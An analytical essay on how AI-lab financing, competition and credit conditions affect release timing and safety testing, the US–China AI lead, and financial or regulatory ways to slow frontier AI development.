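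The delay still seems to have been a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to alignment, security and safeguards. Starting in April, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). But a lab with unmet demand and ample cash can postpone training without much financial strain, so this delay is a weak test of whether debt and compute commitments make companies rush.

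Anthropic's decisions about finished models are a better test. In August, while preparing to list its shares, it disclosed that it had no plans to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had also held back Claude Mythos from February to June. Amodei has written that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it doesn't.

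These cases show that commitments don't always force an early release. Nobody knows how long either lab would have waited without them, though, so the commitments may still have had an effect. The cases are also a biased sample, because a lab has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety but no reason to announce that it cut testing short.

### Debt, competition or shareholders

Competition can push a lab to release early even if it has no debt. If a rival releases a better model first, customers may leave, and Observer notes that several models work equally well for most business tasks, so customers choose the cheapest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if it couldn't be sure a model was safe. One of its executives said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. This was before Anthropic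 signed its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April and before Apollo arranged Anthropic's chip loans in June. Those deals can't have caused the change, though Anthropic may have expected them.

Shareholders can also want a quick release, even if the company has no debt. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, which gave them a reason to want good news beforehand. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before the sale, which fits that motive, but it had also released models in September and October, so the timing was not unusual.

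Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders have little direct power over the company. They could still lower the share price by selling, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9%. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though it suggests they weren't alarmed by it.

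The three pressures should shorten testing at different times.

| Pressure | When testing should get shorter | Where the effect should be weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and commitments | Cash is low, or a large payment or new loan is coming | Companies with plenty of cash |
| Competition | A rival has released, or is about to release, a better model | A lab with a clear lead |
| Shareholders | A share sale or financial results are coming | A lab that founders control, with no sale planned |

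The pressures also reinforce one another. A rival's release can reduce a lab's revenue, which makes its commitments harder to pay and lowers its share price. To separate the effects of these pressures, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, how long the lab tested it, when the lab first planned to release it and how many months of cash the lab had at the time. They could then compare several releases from the same lab, which would reduce the effect of differences in safety culture between labs.

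Google is a useful comparison because its parent company can pay for computing with money from its older businesses. If Google shortened its tests as much as OpenAI did whenever a rival released a better model, competition would be the likelier cause. If OpenAI shortened its tests only when its cash ran low, debt and compute commitments would be likelier.

Data centers that open late because of power shortages could provide an even better test. A lab often starts paying for a site only when it is ready, so a late grid connection postpones the payments for reasons unrelated to the next model's safety. If these commitments make labs rush releases, a lab should test its models for longer when the payments start later. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that a lab delayed a release because it lacked the chips to serve customers.

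## What a Western credit shock would do to the US–China balance

Chinese labs trail the best American labs by roughly half a year, so a credit shock that delayed American labs by several months might erase the American lead, but only if Chinese labs could keep advancing in the meantime. Chinese labs have much less money than their American rivals, though in late 2026 Chinese executives were more worried about chips than about funding.

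### How Chinese companies pay for AI

As in the US, some of China's biggest AI spenders are technology companies with large older businesses. Tencent, the owner of China's most popular messaging app, spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capex in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60%. Together they spent about a tenth as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also invests heavily in AI, but it is private and doesn't publish comparable figures.

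Alibaba already depends on outside money. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, doesn't expect it to turn positive until the second half of 2028, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI. Its chip-design unit, T-Head, has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports. But Alibaba's market value had more than halved in just over a year, to $216 billion, making share sales an expensive way to raise money.

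The companies that mainly develop models are much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised a little over $1 billion between them. Anthropic's public offering in November raised more than $80 billion.

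The Chinese state also finances chips and AI through investment funds and banks. Its third semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) of capital, and a national AI fund launched in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. That same month, the state-controlled Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. The bank's financing comes to about $30 billion a year, or 4% of what the four American hyperscalers were on track to spend in 2026, and only part of it will pay for computing power.

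Borrowing is cheaper in China. At the end of 2025, ten-year government bonds yielded a little under 2% there and a little over 4% in the US. The US yield has since risen to about 5%, so if Chinese yields have stayed near 2%, the gap is now about three percentage points. Part of the gap reflects China's very low inflation, so the difference in real borrowing costs is smaller. Cutting the cost of capital from 6% to 3% would lower the yearly charge for the $50 billion example campus by about 10%.

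### Cheap credit and scarce chips

Those who expect China to gain from a Western credit shock point out that the Chinese state controls the country's largest banks and can tell them to keep lending when American investors, expecting losses, would stop. American labs would then cut back while Chinese labs kept building. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that "every month counts" with an American lead of only six to nine months.

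People who argue that slower AI progress in the US would help China usually have a deliberate slowdown in mind. Leavy (2026) objects to Anthropic's proposals on these grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts part of the objection. In September he warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). A credit shock could help China more, because the US government could reverse a deliberate slowdown but might struggle to bring lenders back.

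The opposing argument is that Chinese labs can't use more money because they can't buy enough good chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with Chinese labs and supports export controls, but Chinese companies have given stronger evidence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said new American chip restrictions would delay the company's next model, even though it had just raised its capex sixfold. Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets and investment plans because of changing chip rules. If Alibaba were short only of money, tighter chip rules would give it no reason to spend less.

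Over several years, though, money can increase the supply of chips. State funds can finance factories, and Wu expects T-Head's output to rise substantially in 2027 or 2028. Lau predicted that the American restrictions would speed up Chinese chip development. Tencent says it can already run its finished models on a small number of domestic chips, and that the restrictions mainly affect training. Cheap Chinese credit would therefore add little to frontier training in 2027 but could matter much more by 2030, especially if American investment stayed low until then.

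### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Lag behind the best American models | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open models |
| Epoch AI | About 7 months on average | Chinese models, by release date |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Dozens of AI tests |
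| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His own judgment |

Most of the best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, but Epoch AI's four-month estimate leaves out models that Chinese companies keep private. The estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, covers only one skill. Amodei gave his range in his November essay, as WPXI reports, but didn't say how he arrived at it.

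Release dates probably understate the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch AI's average for the lead to about nine months.

A lead in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-month lead represents about twice as much progress as it did before.

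### A shock that hits only the US

If American labs lose funding and Chinese labs don't, the simplest way to estimate the new American lead is to subtract the American delay from the current lead. With a lead of 6.5 months, a two-month delay would leave 4.5 months, and a seven-month delay would put China half a month ahead.

This assumes that Chinese labs would advance at the same pace whatever American labs did, but they learn a lot from American models. They can train on those models' answers (distillation), copy methods that have already worked, and wait for training data to get cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. It cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that the top US labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. According to the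 institute, Chinese labs have made up about half of that lead through distillation.

A Chinese lab can therefore reach a given level of capability in two ways. It can follow an American lab and arrive 6.5 months after it, or work alone and arrive 13 months after the American lab would have without a funding cut. The next table assumes the Chinese lab takes the faster route, and uses the delays calculated earlier for a funding cut. A negative number means China is ahead.

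| Change in American funding or compute | US delay, months | Lead if China doesn't depend on the US | Lead if China can follow the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending frozen for one year | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| The same, with lasting effects on later purchases | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Compute frozen for one year | 7 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Compute growth halved for several years | 13 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress halved | 31 | −24.5 | −18 |

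If Chinese labs depend on following American ones, a shock narrows the lead only if it delays American labs by more than about six months. Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays of several years, which would be long enough to erase the lead. But the bottom rows hold only if Chinese labs working alone could keep up the pre-shock American pace for years, which would require far more chips than they have.

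American labs are trying to make their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The labs can't hide everything, because customers who use a model for programming still see the code it writes and the commands it runs. If these defenses worked completely, the American lead would start at 13 months instead of 6.5, but each month of American delay would then shorten it by a month.

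Financial pressure could also help Chinese labs if it made American labs release models sooner. Chinese labs would then have newer models to learn from, even though American research hadn't sped up.

### How the shock could spread to China

A slump in American data center construction would hurt Chinese exporters, such as the factories that make many of the optical parts connecting chips in those data centers. These exporters don't train frontier models, so the effect on Chinese labs would be mostly indirect.

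The stock market is a more direct link, since Alibaba has relied on selling shares. Its third-quarter profit also looked healthier than its cash flow because it included 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment income, largely from gains in the value of its holdings. That income exceeded its net profit of 64.4 billion yuan. A worldwide fall in share prices could turn those gains into losses. State banks could replace some of the lost funding, but startups would probably find it harder to get their help than a company as large as Alibaba would.

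A Western credit shock would also lower some costs for Chinese companies. Alibaba attributes part of its higher capex to rising prices for chip components. If American buyers canceled orders, the components that export controls don't cover would get cheaper.

The Chinese market could also become more concentrated. *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, in The Straits Times, reports that analysts at the investment bank Nomura expect Alibaba and ByteDance to cope better with the new chip rules than independent labs, except perhaps DeepSeek. The analysts cite the two companies' existing chips and greater financial strength. That financial strength would also help them in a credit squeeze.

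### Where surplus chips could go

If American neoclouds failed, their chips could become cheap just as Chinese labs wanted more. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced ones, but until November 2026 it appeared that they could rent them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers. (BIS here is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.)

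A rule that took effect on November 19 largely closes this route. Suppliers now need a license for any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic's contract for xAI's data centers covers the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

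The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data center in Malaysia lost its American tenant, it would need a license to rent the machines to a Chinese lab, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the buyer is an American company that meets the reporting requirements.

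Chinese labs could still get access to some chips. A lab might rent a few hundred at each of many unconnected sites, which would be enough for small experiments or serving users but poorly suited to a large training run. Smuggling would also become more tempting, because a bankrupt owner's creditors want the highest price and may not ask who the final customer is. The US has responded to suspected smuggling by adding an Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to a trade blacklist, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

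How strictly the US enforces the rule could matter as much as a moderate credit shock. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that overseas rentals could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### Chipmakers looking for new buyers

When American customers want every chip Nvidia can make, selling to China adds little to Nvidia's total sales. If American orders collapsed, China would be the largest market Nvidia couldn't freely sell to, and the company would have a strong reason to lobby for looser export controls. It could argue that Chinese sales would save American jobs and keep Chinese labs dependent on American technology.

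American companies already use the rivalry with China to argue for policies that suit them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have invoked it in debates over regulation, military contracts and export controls. Both sides of a fight over chip sales could invoke the rivalry too. For example, labs such as Anthropic can argue that the sales would strengthen a dangerous competitor.

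In November 2026, policy was moving toward tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia had stopped shipping even its older H200 chips to China, though the Trump administration had approved some sales. Zvi reports that Amodei was supporting three bills to strengthen chip controls. But a falling stock market may change the government's priorities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, and Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Trump stepped in to reinstate him after the market dropped. If that account is right, the White House may also listen to Nvidia on exports when the company's shares are falling.

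### Which shocks would narrow the gap

The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough way to compare these possibilities. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount, then:

lead in months = 13 × ln(American compute / Chinese compute) / ln 16

Halving American computing power would therefore reduce the lead by only about three months. The table applies the formula one year after a shock. It assumes that both countries' computing power would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold and, as in the earlier chip example, that American computing power grows 1.8-fold if chip spending freezes and 1.4-fold if that spending halves. The results are for labs that don't learn from each other, so they start from a 13-month lead rather than the observed 6.5 months.

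| One year after the shock | American lead, months |
|---|---|
| No shock | 13.0 |
| US spending freezes, China keeps expanding | 11.3 |
| US spending halves, China keeps expanding | 10.1 |
| Spending freezes in both countries | 13.0 |
| US spending freezes, China loses a third of its compute | 13.2 |
| US spending freezes, China buys a tenth of the chips Americans no longer want | 9.4 |

A one-year freeze in American spending would narrow the US lead by less than two months, and China's loss of overseas rentals could cancel that out. Selling China a tenth of the unwanted chips would narrow the lead by about as much again, because China has so little computing power that a small share of American orders would greatly increase it. Export policy during a credit shock could therefore affect the balance at least as much as the shock itself.

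A long American slump is the main exception. If American spending stayed frozen for three years while China's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the American lead would shrink to about six months even without any chip sales. China would need far more domestic chips to sustain that growth, so the lead would be most at risk if the slump lasted until Chinese factories could supply them.

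## Finance as a brake on AI, by accident or by design

A credit shock would slow AI by accident, but governments and investors could also use finance to slow it on purpose. Raising interest rates is the least targeted method, and at least one commentator suspects the Federal Reserve of using it for this purpose.

### What the central banks have said

The Federal Reserve left its policy rate at 3.75–4.00% in October 2026, after a quarter-point rise in September. Almost all policymakers thought further rises would probably be appropriate, and AI was part of the reason. According to the October minutes, quoted in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), many observed that AI demand was "continuing to strain supply and raise prices of technology-related consumer goods," while the "vast majority" pointed to energy prices.

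In the minutes, most policymakers also noted that AI debt had grown quickly, much of it through "complex and opaque financing structures" (The Business Times, *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show*). In January, only a few had thought that AI funding in opaque private markets needed watching, according to Exame's *Fed endurece tom sobre impacto da IA na estabilidade financeira dos EUA* (2026).

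After the October meeting, a reporter asked Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh whether rates had to rise further because AI was less sensitive to them than housing. Warsh said he had always doubted that AI was immune. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, pointing out that borrowing costs had jumped for some riskier companies since September (Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle*).

The timing fits his account, but a quarter-point rise adds less than 1% to the yearly capital charge on the $50 billion example campus, which is too little to explain the squeeze by itself. The rise may still have prompted investors to examine risky loans more closely.

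Some economists still think AI companies barely respond to interest rates. William English, a former Federal Reserve economist, told Hindustan Times that companies in a winner-take-all race want to be first. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach." If they are right, the Federal Reserve can offset inflation from AI only by making borrowing more expensive for homebuyers and small businesses. If Warsh is right, it needs fewer rate increases, but each one slows AI more.

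Realtid reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) has compared the rapid shift to debt funding with both the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage bubble of the 2000s, though it doesn't call AI a bubble. A more reassuring earlier ECB analysis, described by the Catalan newspaper Ara, compared private credit, which funds part of the AI buildout, with subprime mortgages. Each market totaled roughly $1.5 trillion, but private credit was only about half as large relative to the American economy. The ECB added that a panic is less likely in private credit because it relies on little debt and mostly long-term funding.

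Neither the Federal Reserve nor the European Central Bank (ECB) has said it aims to slow AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that policymakers "do not target levels of financial markets," according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. ECB president Christine Lagarde wants international controls on AI, but she proposes modelling them on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

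The financial commentator Ed Dowd suggests that the Federal Reserve may want to prick the AI bubble before its debts endanger the wider financial system, and may be using inflation as a pretext. He calls this speculation. His evidence is the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion estimate of AI commitments, Warsh's answer in October, and his long-standing dislike of large bond purchases. One would also expect all three from a central bank that was fighting inflation and worried about bad loans.

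The October decision counts against Dowd's theory. Inflation was about 3.6%, so officials who wanted to burst a bubble had an easy excuse to raise rates again. The Fed held rates steady instead, and many officials wanted more time to assess matters such as AI demand and financing conditions, according to RTTNews' *Fed Minutes Confirm Most Officials Expect Further Rate Hikes* (2026). A few also considered setting up a dedicated way to buy assets when markets are in trouble, which would soften a crash.

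### Limits on bank and insurer lending

Several American regulators favor stricter treatment of bank lending, though their aim is to protect the banks. "A few" Federal Reserve policymakers considered raising banks' capital requirements in October. The Fed's Barr had warned in June that lower requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). In November the OCC, which supervises national banks, cautioned lenders about opaque funding and fast-depreciating hardware (Hill 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

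A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Suppose regulators raised that part from 10% to 15% for data center loans. A bank with $1 billion of spare capital could then lend $6.7 billion instead of $10 billion. If its shareholders want a 12% return and its other funding costs 5%, the interest rate on each loan would have to rise by 0.35 percentage points. That adds only about 1% to the example campus's yearly charge, so the rule would work mainly by reducing how much banks can lend.

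Regulators could also cap lending to the whole industry. International rules generally limit a bank's exposure to one company to 25% of its core capital, but they set no limit for a sector. A bank with $200 billion of core capital could have $50 billion of exposure to each of seven AI companies, or $350 billion in total.

Either rule would take years to affect a training run. If a bank turned down a construction loan for a data center in 2027, the data center wouldn't be there in 2029, and a lab would have fewer chips to train the model it had planned. Either rule would affect small developers first, because hyperscalers can sell bonds instead of borrowing from banks, so it would probably concentrate AI development more than slow it.

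Banks already have ways around such limits. Nadig's *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'* reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan were among the banks trying to offload AI debt in November, in some cases to make room for more of it.

The investors who take over the risk are often outside the reach of bank regulators. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said tools for managing systemic risk outside the banks were still limited, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. The ECB is considering limits on hedge funds' borrowing. Insurers face capital charges, but in the US these depend heavily on credit ratings. Investors were demanding higher yields from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same rating, and the ECB thinks this may be because they consider the hyperscalers' ratings too generous. If they are right, capital charges based on those ratings are too low.

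European rules alone would do little to slow AI. Euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries by June, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. American banks matter far more, but strict new American limits are less likely because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has dismissed the idea that the AI boom is a systemic risk (Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026)).

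### Disclosure rules

Officials have complained about secrecy more than they have proposed specific remedies. Dowd quotes Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, as saying that "nobody hides good news." Barr noted that companies generally report off-balance-sheet obligations before discounting, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary debt. A disclosure rule could require companies to list what they owe each year, which contracts they can cancel and what would trigger each guarantee.

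Disclosure could lead lenders to refuse the next data center loan if the guarantor had already promised too much, and a lab would eventually have less computing power. But it could also make borrowing cheaper for a company whose obligations were smaller than investors feared, so it would improve lending decisions without necessarily slowing AI. Companies could avoid some disclosure by putting contracts in private firms that don't publish accounts, or by signing short leases that they expect to renew.

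Disclosure might be more useful to AI regulators than to anyone trying to restrict credit. TeraWulf's July filing, for example, gave the size and delivery dates of its Kentucky lease. If a government also knew the tenant's name and the type of chips, it would know a year or more ahead which lab was going to get a large cluster.

### Taxes on computing

Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies could pay the government a tax of about 3% of the revenue they earn when people use their models. He wanted to share the gains from AI, not to slow AI development. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the tax would cost the company about $2 billion a year. It would apply to sales but not to the chips a lab uses for its own research, so it would slightly encourage labs to give more computing power to research.

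A tax on chips would affect training more directly. A 10% tax on the example campus's $35 billion of chips and equipment would add $3.5 billion to the purchase price and about $0.8 billion to the yearly charge. A rise of about 2.4 percentage points in the cost of capital would raise the yearly charge by the same amount. But chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a little over four months of hardware progress would offset the tax, and the government would have to keep raising it to continue slowing AI.

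The tax would also affect hospitals, universities and ordinary cloud customers. Legislators could instead tax only training runs above a certain size, but labs might then split their training into several stages, spend more on inference, or train in a country without the tax. Taxing chip makers on each sale would be harder to escape because there are so few chip makers, but it would again affect users other than AI labs.

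### Conditions set by investors

In November 2026, investors mostly wanted AI companies to spend less because they doubted the returns. Bank of America surveyed 169 market participants who manage $461 billion. Its strategist Michael Hartnett read the answers as a clear message to companies to suspend AI spending, according to Infostart's *A tőzsdén már alkonyodik az AI-céges részvényeknek?* (2026). Just over half of the respondents expected one of the largest hyperscalers to announce a capex cut within six months.

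Some shareholders have asked for more attention to AI's risks. The American investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta report on AI-generated misinformation. The proposals didn't win a majority, and the reports wouldn't have stopped any training runs.

Conditions in a funding contract have more force. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut its planned investment in OpenAI if the lab didn't restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. Lenders could similarly set safety conditions. Anthropic's chip loans, for instance, pay out in stages, and lenders in a future deal could withhold a payment until outside evaluators approved the lab's safeguards.

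But lenders have little reason to ask for this, because a lab that pauses may earn less and miss its payments. Some existing terms discourage pausing, such as the revenue conditions on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom. A lab could also take money from a less demanding investor. That is hardest when capital is scarce, so investors would have most influence over safety during a credit squeeze, when they are also most worried about being repaid.

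### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Other proposals would limit AI development directly. Amodei has proposed a waiting period that would delay a step in development by 60 to 90 days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capability thresholds, which trigger restrictions once a model can do something specified in advance, such as carry out a serious cyberattack.

A waiting period before release makes every model arrive two or three months late but doesn't change the pace, because labs can start on the next model in the meantime. Delays can add up, however, if labs have to wait before each new training run.

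Causing a similar delay through finance would take a very large spending cut. By the earlier estimate, a one-year freeze in chip spending would delay AI capabilities by about two months. If the four largest hyperscalers held their capex at the 2026 level, they would spend about $300 billion less in 2027 than forecast. By comparison, leaving the $50 billion campus completely idle for 60 to 90 days would cost $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion in capital charges, and a lab that had to wait could still use the chips to serve customers.

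| Measure | Aimed at frontier training? | How easily it can be reversed | Reach abroad | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | No | Rates within weeks, canceled buildings over years | Wide, but weak in China | Budgets may shrink |
| Lending limits | No | Slowly, through new rules | Weak unless countries coordinate | Weaker labs may cut back |
| Disclosure rules | No | Easily | Companies listed in the country | Small |
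| Chip tax | Only with exemptions | Needs new legislation | Weak if labs can build elsewhere | Depends on how the revenue is spent |
| Investor conditions | If the contract says so | By renegotiation | Wherever the investor's money goes | Good if they require safety work |
| Waiting period | Yes | Ends by itself | Only countries that agree | More time, with budgets intact |
| Capability threshold | Yes | Ends when the lab meets the requirement | Only countries that agree | Rewards better safeguards |

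Direct limits on AI are better targeted and easier to undo than financial ones, but harder to enforce. A bank regulator can inspect a loan, but a regulator enforcing a capability threshold has to know what a model can do, and the lab may underestimate this or test the model too late. A waiting period is simpler to check if outsiders can see when it starts. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could verify the original date of the training run it postponed in November.

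Chinese labs could keep working during an American waiting period, and they could keep borrowing from state banks during an American credit squeeze. But a government can end a waiting period if a rival refuses to join, whereas after a credit squeeze it can't quickly restore lenders' confidence or finish buildings that developers have abandoned.

Local voters have found another way to slow construction. Lichtenberg cites a count of 44 places that passed measures restricting data centers in the November elections, and the governors-elect of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. Such limits affect even companies with plenty of cash, but they are as poorly targeted as a credit squeeze because they also stop data centers that would never train a frontier model.

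### Whether a crash would buy useful time

Some people who want to restrict AI would welcome a crash. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, argued in 2024 that a crash was the best chance to restrict it. Companies would have less money for lobbying and chips, and voters who had lost savings might support stricter rules. A crash could also give researchers more time to study existing models before more capable ones arrived.

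The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that even a deliberate pause would probably backfire. Safety researchers learn by working with the most capable models, she reasoned, so they would make less progress without new ones. She also warned of an overhang, in which unused computing power and better methods build up during the pause and progress speeds up suddenly once it ends. Sam Altman, who as head of OpenAI had an obvious interest in building advanced AI sooner, made a related argument the same year. He wrote that doing so could make its arrival more gradual because there would be less spare computing power.

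The size of the leap depends on how much idle computing capacity the crash leaves behind. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If compute stops growing for two years while algorithms keep improving, labs fall about 14 months behind the old trend. If they can use idle chips to run a training job five times as large, they recover seven of those months almost at once. The crash still causes a delay, but governments and safety researchers face seven months' worth of progress in a single step.

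That leap requires chips that someone bought and then stopped using, which is more likely if demand for AI collapses than if lenders refuse to fund new buildings. A credit squeeze like the one in autumn 2026 would mostly leave sites unbuilt, and labs would need years to build them once funding returned. Algorithms would still improve in the meantime. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden catch-ups of this kind in other technologies and found no clear example. AI may differ because labs can copy a better method within weeks.

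The harm a crash does to safety work could outweigh the benefit of the extra time. Suppose 100 researchers have 24 months to prepare for a dangerous capability, which gives them 2,400 months of work. A crash that delays the capability by six months raises this to 3,000 if everyone keeps their job. If 20 of them lose their jobs, the total falls back to 2,400, and if 50 do, it falls to 1,500. The six-month delay therefore helps only if safety staffing falls by less than a fifth.

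The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 hurt independent AI safety researchers more than it hurt Anthropic, a frontier lab in which FTX had invested about $500 million. FTX's charitable fund, a major supporter of safety research, shut down and left many promised grants unpaid. Anthropic kept operating, and the bankrupt exchange later sold its stake in the company to other investors.

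It is less clear whether a crash would weaken the more cautious labs. Anthropic had ample cash when it moved technical staff to safety work in late 2026, and a lab struggling to pay for its computing power would find such a move much harder. But investors favored Anthropic over OpenAI in the autumn squeeze, so scarce capital doesn't always go to the less careful company. A deeper crash might instead favor Google and Meta, which can fund AI from their older businesses. The effect on safety would then depend on how those two companies behaved with fewer rivals.
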